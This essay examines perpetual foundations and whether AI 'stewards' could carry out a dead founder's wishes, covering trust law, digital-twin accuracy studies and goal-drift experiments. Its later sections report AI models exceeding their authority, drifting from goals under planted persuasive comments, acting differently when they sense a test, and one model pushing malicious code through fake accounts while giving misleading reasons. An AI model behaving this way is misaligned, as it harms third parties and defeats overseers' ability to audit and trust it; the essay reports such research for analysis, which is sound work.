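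In *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts held that the term had expired in June 1991 and that the city and the state should choose what to do with the money. The legislature then gave it to the school, according to a note added to a reprint of Nealon's report. The fund had roughly tripled since 1959, from $1.6 million to $4.6 million, but American prices had more than quadrupled. The school waited more than thirty years for money that the living had already agreed to give it, and got about a third less in real terms.

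But Jefferson's principle doesn't answer the court's reasoning, which was that Franklin's gift belonged to the people of 1991 and the people of 1958 wanted to spend it. Letting the living do as they please with an endowment frees them from the wishes of the dead, but leaves later generations unprotected from them. The fund also did some good during the wait by making student loans, which somewhat weakens what the managers had told the court.

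*Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes a different objection from Madison, who replied that the living can claim the earth only in its natural state. The improvements made by the dead, he wrote, "form a charge against the living who take the benefit of them", and the living can pay it only by carrying out the will of the dead. His argument fits foundations better than land, because a fund of shares consists entirely of what people have made. It suggests that anyone who accepts a founder's money owes the founder something, but it doesn't show that the obligation should last for ever, since most debts end once they are paid.

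Jefferson's main example was public debt, which takes money from later generations. A founder gives them money with conditions, and they can refuse it. Whether the conditions wrong anyone depends on who owned the wealth when the founder died. If it went back to society, as Jefferson thought, the founder had no right to attach terms to it. If the founder could have spent it all instead, people born later have less to complain about. Most legal systems fall between these views. They let owners leave property to whomever they like, but tax it and limit how long the owners can control it. Charities are exempt from these time limits, and that exemption needs a separate defence.

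### Power that voters cannot remove

Even if a founder had excellent foresight and everyone alive accepted the terms, the founder would still have more influence over schools, medicine or the arts than other citizens, only because of the money. Several scholars have recently revived the old charge that this makes foundations undemocratic.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, makes the argument most fully in *Just Giving* (2018). A foundation uses private money to shape public life. It has no customers who can go elsewhere and no voters who can dismiss its board. It can last forever under rules its founder wrote. The public pays for part of it, because founders get tax deductions and its investment income is largely tax-free. Reich concludes that a democracy needs a special reason to allow this, and that a founder's generosity isn't enough.

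Leona Helmsley, a New York hotel owner who died in 2007, left a trust worth perhaps $8 billion, with a statement that named the care of dogs as its main purpose. In a 2008 article in *The New York Times*, the law professor Ray Madoff used the 45 percent federal estate tax rate to calculate that Helmsley had given $4.4 billion to dogs and that other taxpayers had given $3.6 billion. Madoff's book *Immortality and the Law* (2010) describes how American law has increased the power of the dead over property, partly through charitable trusts that can last for ever.

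Her calculation assumes that Helmsley would otherwise have left everything to people who had to pay the tax on it. Helmsley might instead have given it to a hospital and saved just as much tax. The subsidy does give the public, like any partner, a claim to a say in the terms, and the 5 percent payout rule is one result. But the subsidy isn't the root of the problem, because if Congress abolished the deduction, foundations would be smaller and their boards would still answer to no voter.

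In *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022), the philosopher Theodore Lechterman focuses on that deeper problem. Democracy requires citizens to decide common matters as equals, and large private gifts let some of them decide more than others. A gift that continues after death extends this inequality to people who were not yet born. Lechterman would still allow endowments, because they can pass on resources that the living would otherwise use up, and each generation may owe that to the next. But he objects to the donor's control over them, so he wants later generations to be able to revise the terms.

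Reich himself may offer the best reply to the critics, a defence of foundations based on experiment. Companies rarely pay for a social experiment that will never make a profit, and elected officials avoid one that might fail before the next election or take thirty years to succeed. A foundation needs neither profits nor votes, so it can run long experiments, and voters can later decide whether to pay for what works. Carnegie's libraries are a rough example. He paid for a building only if the town promised to support the library from taxes, so local people had to want one.

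Reich's defence is a good reason to have some foundations, but it applies only to those that experiment. It does not justify a fund that has paid for the same concert series since 1950. It also gives little support to the founder's control, because experimenters need to be able to drop what fails, and a founder who fixes the method in advance prevents this. The defence does justify a long life for a foundation, but thirty or fifty years would be enough for most experiments.

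The democratic argument also gives little support to drift. Voters have no more say over the Ford Foundation's trustees than they had over Henry Ford. When trustees abandon a founder's wishes, power passes from one dead person to about a dozen living people who chose one another, not to the living generation Jefferson had in mind. Anyone who objects to foundations because nobody elected them should want public review of a foundation's terms, or a closing date, more than greater freedom for trustees.

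### What drift corrects, and what it doesn't

The argument from obsolescence supports drift better. If founders make mistakes and the world changes, somebody has to be able to notice and act. Cy près allows this, but only through a lawsuit. Trustees who drift can make a small change, see what happens and make another. Trustees willing to disobey Stephen Girard might have admitted Black boys to his school years before a federal court required it.

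Boston's managers made such a change in the 1830s, when they ran short of apprentices and began accepting any applicant who was "simply a mechanic", without insisting on Franklin's full list of qualifications. *The Franklin Trust* (Vierling, 1923) reprints the codicil, in which Franklin admitted that he might have "flattered" himself "with a vain Fancy" and hoped that people would find ways round unforeseen difficulties. This perhaps gave the managers partial permission. The change didn't save the loans, but it was a sensible attempt to keep helping the people Franklin cared about, and it had almost no downside.

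Helmsley's trust shows that giving trustees some freedom can do a lot of good. In 2009 a New York judge ruled that her statement about dogs did not bind the trustees. Of their first $136 million in grants, about $1 million went to animal charities and most of the rest to health care. This was not strictly drift, because the judge found that the trust's own terms gave them the choice, but most people would call it an improvement. But the ruling would also have let them spend the money on something less worthwhile than dogs.

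Philadelphia's officials had the same instructions as the managers in Boston and about as little supervision, and they used the same kind of freedom to cover the city's debts. Drift lets the people in charge change course, but it allows bad changes as easily as good ones. A company that makes a bad change loses customers, and a government may lose the next election, but a foundation still has its endowment the following year. Turgot liked subscriptions for this reason, because a society funded by them would soon run out of money if it wasted it.

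People also struggle to agree on which changes are corrections. Franklin founded the college that became the University of Pennsylvania, and wanted it to give a practical education. History News Network's *After His Bequest to Boost the Laboring Class* reports that he deliberately left it nothing because it had strayed from that plan. The college had failed by his standard, but the great university it became is hardly a failure by Turgot's test of public usefulness. Trustees who change a foundation's course usually believe they are improving it, and the trustees of a captured foundation may believe this just as sincerely.

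When Philadelphia's loan fund ended in 1990, the city planned to spend its share on a concert by Aretha Franklin. After public criticism, the mayor appointed a committee under Whitfield Bell, which recommended spending the money, about $520,000, on grants to school leavers who wanted to learn a trade. The critics got their way because an elected mayor controlled the money. If a self-perpetuating board had made the same plan, the critics would have had nobody to vote against and, in most states, no standing to sue.

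## What an AI steward of a founder's wishes would be

Whitfield Bell's committee could read Benjamin Franklin's codicil but could not ask him how to spend Philadelphia's money. Two American lawyers, Stephen Murphy and David Hirsch, think that later trustees could ask an AI such questions. In the May 2025 issue of *Trusts & Estates*, a professional magazine, they proposed that people train an AI on their own records and leave it to guide their trusts after they die.

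### The settlor-trained trustee

Murphy and Hirsch call an AI steward of this kind "settlor-trained", using the legal word for a trust's founder. In *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, a podcast episode about their article, Murphy (2025) suggests training it on the settlor's emails, texts, social media posts, journals and answers to hypothetical cases. He compares it to a "living letter of wishes". An ordinary letter of wishes tells trustees, without binding them, how the settlor would like them to use their discretion, but it can't respond to events the settlor never imagined.

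Murphy's two examples are Beryl Buck's gift to Marin County and the will of Joseph Pulitzer, the newspaper owner, who died in 1911. Pulitzer left his shares in the New York *World* in trust for his family, told them to keep the paper going for higher motives than profit, and forbade the trustees to sell the shares. The paper later lost a lot of money, and in 1931 a New York judge let the trustees sell, reasoning that Pulitzer had mainly wanted to provide for his family.

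An AI trained on Pulitzer's letters would have faced the same conflict between the newspaper and the family's income. If he never wrote about which should give way, its answer would also have been a guess, though perhaps a better-informed one. If a lawyer had asked him in 1910 what to do if the paper kept losing money, his answer could have gone straight into the will. So part of the benefit comes from asking founders hypothetical questions, and they could write down their answers without any AI. The AI helps with the questions nobody thought to ask before the founder died.

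Murphy describes a range of roles for an AI steward. In the most cautious, the AI advises a human trustee, who can ignore its advice. It could also share decisions with human co-trustees, or act as a trust protector, an outsider with power over some aspect of the trust. In the least cautious, the AI is the main decision-maker, with minimal human oversight.

In most American states only individuals and certain institutions, such as banks, can be trustees. Murphy and Hirsch suggest making a limited liability company the trustee. A human would manage the company, and its operating agreement could require the manager to follow the AI's directions. Murphy presents the manager as a safeguard against the AI's errors and fabrications. But a manager who must follow directions can't reject bad ones, so the agreement would have to specify when the manager may refuse. Whoever interprets that clause would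 hold much of the power that the founder meant to give the AI.

The cautious end of the range may be less mild than it looks. Annino (2026), in *The Fifth Inheritance*, imagines a family foundation asking an AI trained on decades of a donor's decisions, "What causes would grandmother have funded?" Annino, a trusts lawyer, worries less about whether the answer is accurate than about whether anyone in the room feels free to disagree. Trustees can set aside a letter of wishes more easily than they can outvote an AI that answers each objection in grandmother's style.

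Murphy and Hirsch have doubts about their own idea. One concerns tax. McCall, Perotti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Private Wealth 2026* that if a settlor keeps power over who receives an irrevocable trust's money, the property may still count as part of the taxable estate. Control through an AI might have the same effect. This should matter much less to the founder of a charity, because American estates can deduct what they leave to charity. Privacy is as serious a problem for a founder as for anyone else, since a lawsuit over the AI's decisions could put the founder's journals and texts on the record. Murphy and Hirsch also raise the objection to dead-hand control. According to McGuireWoods, the law firm where both are partners, they concluded that the question might not be whether someone can set up such an AI but "whether it should be" done.

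### Four designs for the Ashby sanatorium

Murphy and Hirsch want an AI that predicts what the settlor would say. A founder could instead ask an AI to apply the written terms, pursue the stated purpose or only watch the trustees. These choices correspond roughly to different levels of intent. The choice would matter a great deal at the imaginary sanatorium in Ashby, whose deed requires 200 beds to stay open for people with tuberculosis. Suppose an AI steward had been at work there in 1965, when the beds were empty.

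**Written terms.** An AI that applied the deed would check every payment and refuse any that left fewer than 200 beds open in Ashby. It would have stopped the mayor's allies from building a football stadium. It would also have kept paying nurses to staff empty wards until a court changed the deed, and then applied the new version just as strictly. The great advantage is that anyone could check its decisions against the document, but somebody would still have to tell it whether a bed counts as open when the ward is locked, or when the patient in it has asthma.

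**Stated purpose.** An AI told to relieve people with tuberculosis would have recommended closing the wards years earlier. If the hospital cost $3 million a year and a course of antibiotics cost $100 in India, the same money could treat 30,000 people a year there and almost nobody in Ashby. The AI would disregard the founder's lifelong attachment to the town unless she had made it part of the purpose. It would also have to decide what "relief" means. Curing today's patients, vaccinating children and paying for research that might end the disease in forty years are all defensible readings, and each would direct the money differently. The trustees would still need a judge's permission to act on any of them, because the deed names Ashby.

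**The founder's likely answer.** An AI that predicted what she would say might at first suggest a general clinic in Ashby that turned away drinkers, in line with how she gave all her life. As with any attempt to consult an informed founder, the answer would depend on what the trustees told it about alcoholism and India. They could also keep rewording the question until they got the answer they wanted. The founder could make both kinds of influence harder by fixing in advance what the AI learns about the world and requiring the trustees to keep a public record of every question and answer.

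An AI could watch the trustees but leave every decision to people. It would read the minutes and accounts, compare them with the deed and report apparent breaches. If the trustees quietly shut the wards and spent the income on a concert hall, it could report them within weeks. If they went to court first, it would have nothing to report. It couldn't help them choose what to do with an empty hospital. But a false alarm would waste only an official's afternoon, which does less harm than spending the founder's money on a wrong grant. This design would have suited J. Howard Pew's Freedom Trust, whose mandate was specific enough to check grants against.

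The AI's reports would have to go to someone with the power to act. For most charities that is the state attorney general, whose office often has too few staff to sort through a large number of doubtful warnings. The AI would also have to apply the right law. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review one another's work, UPMIFA covers only a charity's invested funds, while older common-law rules still govern the buildings and other property the charity uses in its work. If the Ashby foundation were a corporation, its hospital and its endowment could fall under different rules.

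### What the law permits

A trustee holds legal title to the trust property, owes duties over it, and may have to pay for neglecting them. Software can't own property or pay damages. Choosing a corporation instead of a trust doesn't avoid the problem, because directors of American nonprofit corporations generally have to be human. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes recent statutes in Idaho and Utah that go further, stopping courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising an AI as a legal person.

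English law reaches a similar result by different reasoning. Trustees may delegate some functions, but Brown argues in *AI and trusteeship* that the law assumes the delegate is a legal person who can bear responsibility. Trustees can therefore use AI for operational work, such as keeping records, but can't hand over their discretion. Brown reports that others are more hopeful. Anselmo Reyes thinks AI could become an acceptable trustee, cheaper and more consistent than people, with human protectors to assist it. Aleksei Gudkov likens AI to a "quasi-person" that people could choose to trust with fiduciary duties, the duties of someone who must act for another's benefit.

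Brown also claims that trusteeship needs a kind of judgement AI lacks. In one of his examples, a 1987 case, an heir entitled to 46 of 80 parts of the shares in a Torquay hotel company asked the trustee to hand them over. The court had the shares sold on the open market instead, because a controlling block was worth more than 46/80 of the total and the other heirs would have lost out. Brown thinks such reasoning is beyond current AI, which is hard to believe when models can prove major theorems. His point about responsibility is much stronger, because however well software reasons, it has no money to compensate heirs for a loss, as a court can make a careless trustee do.

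American law on investment is more flexible. Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, which most states have adopted, trustees may delegate investment if they choose the agent carefully, set the terms of the delegation and review the agent's work periodically. Palkowski, in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, points out that the Act never defines "agent" and that courts mostly examine how the trustee behaved. He concludes that an AI could probably qualify as an agent, although trustees may struggle to show that they chose carefully if nobody can explain how the system reaches its decisions.

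That helps a founder less than it seems to. Palkowski notes that trustees should keep the core discretionary decisions, especially who receives the money. The Ashby trustees could let an AI manage the endowment, but they would have to decide for themselves whether to spend the income in Ashby or India, which is the decision that could depart from the founder's intent.

A directed trust can move those decisions away from the trustee, because the trust document gives an outside party, the trust director, power over some part of the trust. The D.C. Council's *Uniform Directed Trust Act of 2023*, a bill to adopt a model law, treats "trust protector" and "trust adviser" as other names for the same role. O'Brien, in *Law Firms as Trust Directors*, sees directed trusts as part of a trend towards giving settlors more control over the wealth they pass on. The model law defines a director as a person,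 which includes a company but not a program. A founder could still appoint a human or a company as director and tell it to follow an AI.

In *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, Erskine (2026), a lawyer who advises wealthy families, imagines a family trust whose director lets an AI move the assets without human review. In many of the forty-seven states that authorise directed trusts, the director need not owe fiduciary duties, and the trustee is not liable for following the director's instructions. The AI isn't a person, and the beneficiaries in Erskine's example don't know the trust exists, so there may be nobody to hold responsible if the AI causes a loss. A charity is harder to hide, since the attorney general can investigate it and its tax returns are public. But if a foundation's trustee must obey a company that must obey an AI, there could still be nobody answerable for a bad grant. The model law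 is safer on this point because it treats the director as a fiduciary.

In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (2026), the law professor Bridget Crawford gives a more general account of what is missing. Traditionally, every private trust needs identifiable beneficiaries who can enforce its terms. Crawford argues that this rule always existed for enforcement, so that someone with a legal claim could watch the trustee. Modern law allows trusts for pets and frozen human remains, and most likely for the perpetual upkeep of AI companions, but none of these beneficiaries can sue. She argues that such trusts weaken the people who used to have rights and give trustees more discretion. She wants these trusts to have stricter duties, more oversight, and limits on how long they last and how much wealth they can tie up.

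Charitable trusts never had beneficiaries who could sue to enforce them, and the attorney general is a poor substitute. Crawford says trusts need a watcher with a legal claim. An AI could read accounts without tiring and detect every breach, but it could not bring a case. It would be more useful as an aid to someone who can sue, such as the representative whom Montana's 2025 law lets a donor name in an endowment agreement.

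### How well a model can predict one person

An AI can check a payment against a deed without knowing much about the founder's character. Predicting how the founder would answer a new question is harder. Murphy is confident that more data will make the simulation more accurate, but that needs testing. Researchers have tried to predict living people's answers with "digital twins", models that are given a person's past answers and then answer new questions as that person would.

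The best-known early test is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. In the 2024 version, the model matched people's answers 85 percent as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. This is a ratio, not the share of answers the model got right. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) adds that the figure covers only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks, and that nobody who knew the participants well judged the simulations.

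A 2026 revision of the work used a current model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave it survey answers as well as the interviews. The model matched 72.8 percent of participants' answers exactly, while the participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time. Always choosing the sample's most popular answer would have scored 59.3 percent, so the model closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. Founders, too, would contradict some of their own answers within two weeks.

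More detailed information about the participants did not help the model predict their choices about money. The participants had also played five economic games for real stakes. In one, the closest thing in the study to charity, a player decides how much of a sum to give to somebody else. The model's average error across the games was 0.29 with the interview and survey, and 0.27 with only basic facts such as age and party. When participants repeated the games, their own error was 0.21.

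Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, collected answers to about 500 questions from each of 2,058 Americans. Digital twins built from these answers were about 72 percent accurate on questions the researchers had held back, while people's own repeat answers were 82 percent accurate. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article. They scored each twin by closeness, so a twin that answered 6 when the person had answered 5 on a seven-point scale got 83 percent. The twins scored 74.8 percent, which is less impressive given that random answers scored 63 percent.

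Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, had better results in Germany. They gave models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people in a national household survey and tested them on 183 other answers. The table compares the three tests. The German row shows the same model throughout, and the best of the three models reached 78.8 percent.

| Test | Knowing nothing about the person | Knowing basic facts | Knowing the full record |
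|---|---|---|---|
| US opinion survey, exact matches | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| 19 new US studies, closeness | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| German household survey, mostly closeness | 65–66% | 70.6% | 76.2% |

The scores in different rows aren't directly comparable, but the gains within each row are informative. In the new studies, adding hundreds of personal answers to basic facts like age, income and party barely improved the score. In the German test, it raised the score by more than five points. One likely reason is that the German researchers chose their test questions at random from the same questionnaire, so a model given someone's answers about their job and home could often predict the others. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, as trustees would when their founder's plan had failed.

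Peng and colleagues measured how well the twins predicted which people would score higher than others on each question, and found an average correlation of 0.20, where 1 would be perfect. The twins' answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. The twins were also less accurate for people with strong political views. They were more favourable to government regulation of fees, and more willing to pay taxes for health care, than the people they imitated. If a twin of J. Howard Pew had the same tendency, the Freedom Trust would depart from his views from the first day, and the departures would appear to have his approval.

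Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and newer ones should do better on some questions, as the revised interview study suggests. But Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, rebuilt 12 behavioural studies with twins and found that newer models and richer information did not reliably fix the problem. Twins could reproduce an experiment's average result while giving little information about which individuals differed from it. A good average may be enough for market research, but a steward that describes a typical person of the founder's age and class is useless to a foundation.

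Murphy's proposal relies heavily on informal writing. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested the use of such writing more directly in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They gave models people's Facebook posts and had the models answer a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote them. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and the models did worst with people whose traits were unusually strong or weak. The models were old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so current ones may make better predictions from the same posts. The weakness with unusual people still matters, because the donor-intent movement values founders partly for being eccentric.

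A founder could run a fairer test before signing anything. The AI would learn from the founder's letters and gifts up to, say, ten years ago, and then predict the grants made since. Its predictions should be more accurate than those of a model given only the founder's age, politics and wealth. The test would be unreliable for Andrew Carnegie, because any large model's training data already includes what he did next. Peng and colleagues saw a similar effect when their twins reproduced the results of famous experiments but not those of newer ones.

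The AI can handle some of the uncertainty by declining to answer. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes an AI twin for people who take surveys for pay, which answered only when its confidence was above 75 percent and passed the other 48.9 percent of questions back to the person. Its average error on a seven-point scale was 1.22 points across all questions and 0.97 on those it was confident about. A founder's AI could do the same while the founder was alive. After the founder's death, the questions it declined would go to the trustees, who would probably be left with the hardest ones.

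## Whether an AI steward could stay faithful

An AI steward would have to predict its founder as well in its hundredth year as in its first. Its great advantage over human trustees is supposed to be that it can, since a computer file can stay the same for as long as somebody looks after it. But a steward also has to learn about a changing world, and it runs on machines that other people own, and either could change how it behaves.

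### The argument from exact copies

The fullest argument that values could last this way is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Lock-in is a state in which a set of values keeps control for a very long time and hardly anyone can change it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a particular person could, people could build an institution that pursued almost any goal for millions of years. They had world governments in mind more than charities, and they claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that it is likely.

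They argue first that writing preserves too little of a person for anyone to work out what the Bible's authors would have thought about a dilemma created by new technology. An institution with AGI, they say, could instead store a whole artificial mind that had talked through hard cases with the founders, and run it whenever a new case arose.

Copies would protect that mind from damage. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a particular digit wrong before the next check. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the majority value for each digit, an error requires two copies to be wrong at the same digit, and the chance of that is about 3 in a million. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100 million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so the institution would store them far enough apart that one earthquake couldn't destroy them all. Without AGI, a foundation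 could already keep its founder's papers, and the file that makes up an AI model, intact for centuries at little cost.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that storing a program perfectly doesn't guarantee steady behaviour, because the program can still change its aims as it learns. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions mixed in with everything else a person knows. If an AI's values are like that, new experience might shift them.

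The main proposed remedy is to start a fresh copy of the original AI for every important decision and tell it only the facts it needs. The institution would give other copies the same facts in a different order, since an answer that depends on the order is a warning sign. Copies that had learned little would supervise copies that had learned a lot. If an argument kept causing trouble, the institution could refuse to consider it, and a very cautious institution could avoid philosophy altogether.

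In Ashby, someone would have to brief a fresh copy of the steward on everything that had happened since 1920, and its answer would depend on the briefing. Giving several copies different briefings would show whether their answers differed, but not which answer the founder would have preferred.

The last step is defence against outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution with uncontested military and economic power, which could rebuild after almost any disaster and watch anyone who might overthrow it. A foundation has no army and relies on the state to protect its property, and a judge can rewrite its terms, as Judge Ott did for the Barnes Foundation. So the claim about millions of years doesn't apply to a charity, although most founders would be content with a few centuries.

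They call the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure that an AI's aims would stay the same, because they can't rule out every source of drift. Their argument also depends on someone solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the aims its designers intend. Nobody has solved it yet. A blogger who takes the idea seriously describes his own main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*. For a foundation, nearly everything depends on whether the AI's aims stay the same, and researchers have begun to test this.

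### What experiments have found

Goal drift is an AI system's gradual departure, over a long task, from the objective someone gave it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. A system message, the standing instructions a model receives first, told the model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter the model bought and sold shares, and received news stories about more successful rivals and emails from unhappy investors. These all supported the opposite goal, but none contained an order to change course.

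The drift score measured how much less of its budget a model put into the right companies under pressure than in an undisturbed run. A fall from 80 percent to 60 percent gave a score of 0.2. Models that were simply given the goal of profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after thirty quarters. Drift almost disappeared when the system message added that profit was their "one and only goal".

In a harder test, the model had to seek profit until the fund reached a certain size and then go back to cutting emissions. This resembles Franklin's plan, under which each city built up its fund for a century before spending most of it. The longer the models spent seeking profit, the more they drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted badly after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest, never made a wrong purchase in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that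 models read). But it sometimes failed to sell all the shares left over from the earlier phase, and the other models were worse at this. A steward with this fault would make suitable new grants but leave unsuitable old ones running.

The most likely cause is imitation. A record full of the model's own earlier replies, which it tended to continue, did much more harm than meaningless filler of the same length. But few of the supporting correlations were statistically significant, so this explanation is only plausible.

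Those models are now old. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all of them kept to their goal for thirty quarters under pressure. The models then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already moved away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Some others recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered reliably. In a second simulation, about prioritising emergency room patients, nearly all the models recovered, so the danger depends a good deal on the task.

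More recent results are better still. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), AI agents built browser games over hours and about a thousand model calls, and none of the systems drifted from its goal, though nothing was pushing them to. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes an earlier test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. The models usually made a profit, but each had some runs that collapsed, and they rarely recovered. A steward's collapse would at least be easy to notice. Nobody has run an AI on one mandate for a human lifetime, and these tests were far shorter than that.

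A steward at work for years would also produce far more text than a model can take in at once. The software that runs AI agents deals with this by replacing older material with a short summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, then a long stretch of routine work, then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was still in view. After one round of summarising, they broke it 30 percent of the time, because the summary often left the rule out.

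Violations rose most for rules specific to one organisation, such as spending limits, going from zero to 50 percent. Violations of general safety rules, which models tend to follow anyway, rose by only 6 points. An AI steward would therefore lose a founder's unusual instructions, such as the Ashby founder's refusal to help drinkers, long before it lost a rule against theft. The loss is easy to prevent. Chen found none when the rule was in the system message, which the software does not summarise, or when the software put the rule back after every summary.

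Majority votes among copies are less reassuring. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), agents that exceeded their authority on a task at least once did so in 83 to 86 percent of repeated attempts. If each copy errs 85 percent of the time, a majority of three will err about 94 percent of the time, so voting makes things worse. Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only for random lapses, and these were mostly not random.

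### Changes that come from outside the model

Most foundations would rent a model from the company that made it, and companies stop offering old models. A founder could instead choose a model that anyone may download and pay somebody to keep it running. That steward would never change, but it would fall behind newer models. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution may struggle to supervise AI systems much more capable than its own, and might have to ban them. A foundation can't ban them, so in 2076 its steward from 2026 would have to judge applications that people had written with the help of much newer models.

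If the foundation does replace its model, small differences can add up. Suppose it does so every two years for a century, and each new model changes the answers to 1 percent of questions. If no later change restores an old answer, the fiftieth replacement will match the original on only about 60 percent of questions. The foundation could catch this by testing each new model against the original as well as its predecessor, but only if it still had the original.

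The new model also has to read the old one's records to learn what the foundation has promised to whom. It could inherit mistakes from them, as Qwen3 did in the investment test. Notes can also pass on attitudes. Hall and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, quote a note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro left for its future self in one of their experiments, advising it to "remember the feeling of having no voice". One note doesn't show how common this is, but a steward could leave such notes for decades.

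A developer can also retrain a model and keep its name, and the foundation might not notice until its grants changed. Errors in different developers' models might not cancel out either. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played people with set values who talked to one another repeatedly. Only 1.9 to 6.4 percent of these characters shifted their values, depending on the model, but in every model the shift was towards concern with survival and security. Stewards that imitated very different founders might slowly become more alike, which is what Meyerson feared from professional trustees.

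Human managers are another source of change, because they would constantly give the steward new instructions. Menon and colleagues set profit as the goal in the system message, then sent an ordinary message asking for low emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system message in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the later message. A steward that behaved like the second group would serve the founder only until a programme officer asked for something else. Vague instructions, such as John D. MacArthur's remark that his trustees would have to figure it out, make this more likely. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) is about agents in small businesses that faced steady but not hostile pressure without a specified goal. It links their lapses more to how people set them up than to how capable the models were.

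Applicants for grants would have a strong incentive to manipulate the steward. The closest test is *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026). Agents worked through twelve programming requests under a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. The code contained comments arguing against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to an urgent notice about regulators.

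GPT-5 mini at first obeyed a rule that put speed above security, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule every time. Agents rarely shifted from security towards speed. Agents broke their rules mainly when the comments appealed to values they had learned in training. Arike and colleagues likewise found that messages worked best when they appealed to being helpful or avoiding harm.

Some of this is sensible, since a human programmer might also stop after reading that regulators had objected. But the agents had no way to tell whether the notice was real. An applicant to the Ashby foundation could write that refusing to treat drinkers breaches medical ethics, attach an official-looking letter, and send a slightly different version every year. The steward would be most vulnerable where the founder's values differed most from those its developer had trained into it. The three value conflicts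 in the study all involved security or privacy, so it is not yet clear whether an appeal about religion or economics would work as well.

Finally, the meaning of the founder's words can change even if the text is preserved exactly. Finnveden and colleagues consider this especially hard to handle. The Ashby founder wanted to relieve people with tuberculosis. About a quarter of the world's population carries the bacterium without being ill, and doctors now treat many carriers to stop the disease from developing. If carriers count, the number of people her money is meant for rises from roughly ten million a year to about two billion. An error-correcting code can't settle whether they count, and two faithful stewards could reasonably disagree.

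### Checking the steward after the founder's death

A living founder can object to a steward's decisions. After the founder dies, nobody can say with authority whether a decision is faithful, and researchers have no agreed test for it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), which considers AI agents that adapt their orders to new intelligence, says that distinguishing acceptable adaptation from goal drift is an open challenge. In *3D GameDev Arena*, one model's adherence to its original plan fell from 100 to 91.4 percent late in long tasks. The researchers could call this adaptation because most of the extra work had been approved along the way, but a steward can't get approval from a dead founder.

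The obvious substitute is to test the steward with invented cases, such as an application from the mayor's football club. This works only if the steward treats invented cases like real ones. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a pseudonymous post, discusses Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2. By looking inside the model, Anthropic found that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the chance that such awareness is more common than the company believes among the limitations of its assessment.

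Experts with far more access than any foundation would have can disagree about what a good test result means. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the software of a real developer unconnected to the test. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models knowing they were being tested.

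Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it had said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its explanations were therefore a bad guide to what it would do. An auditor should judge a steward by its grants and give little weight to its stated reasons.

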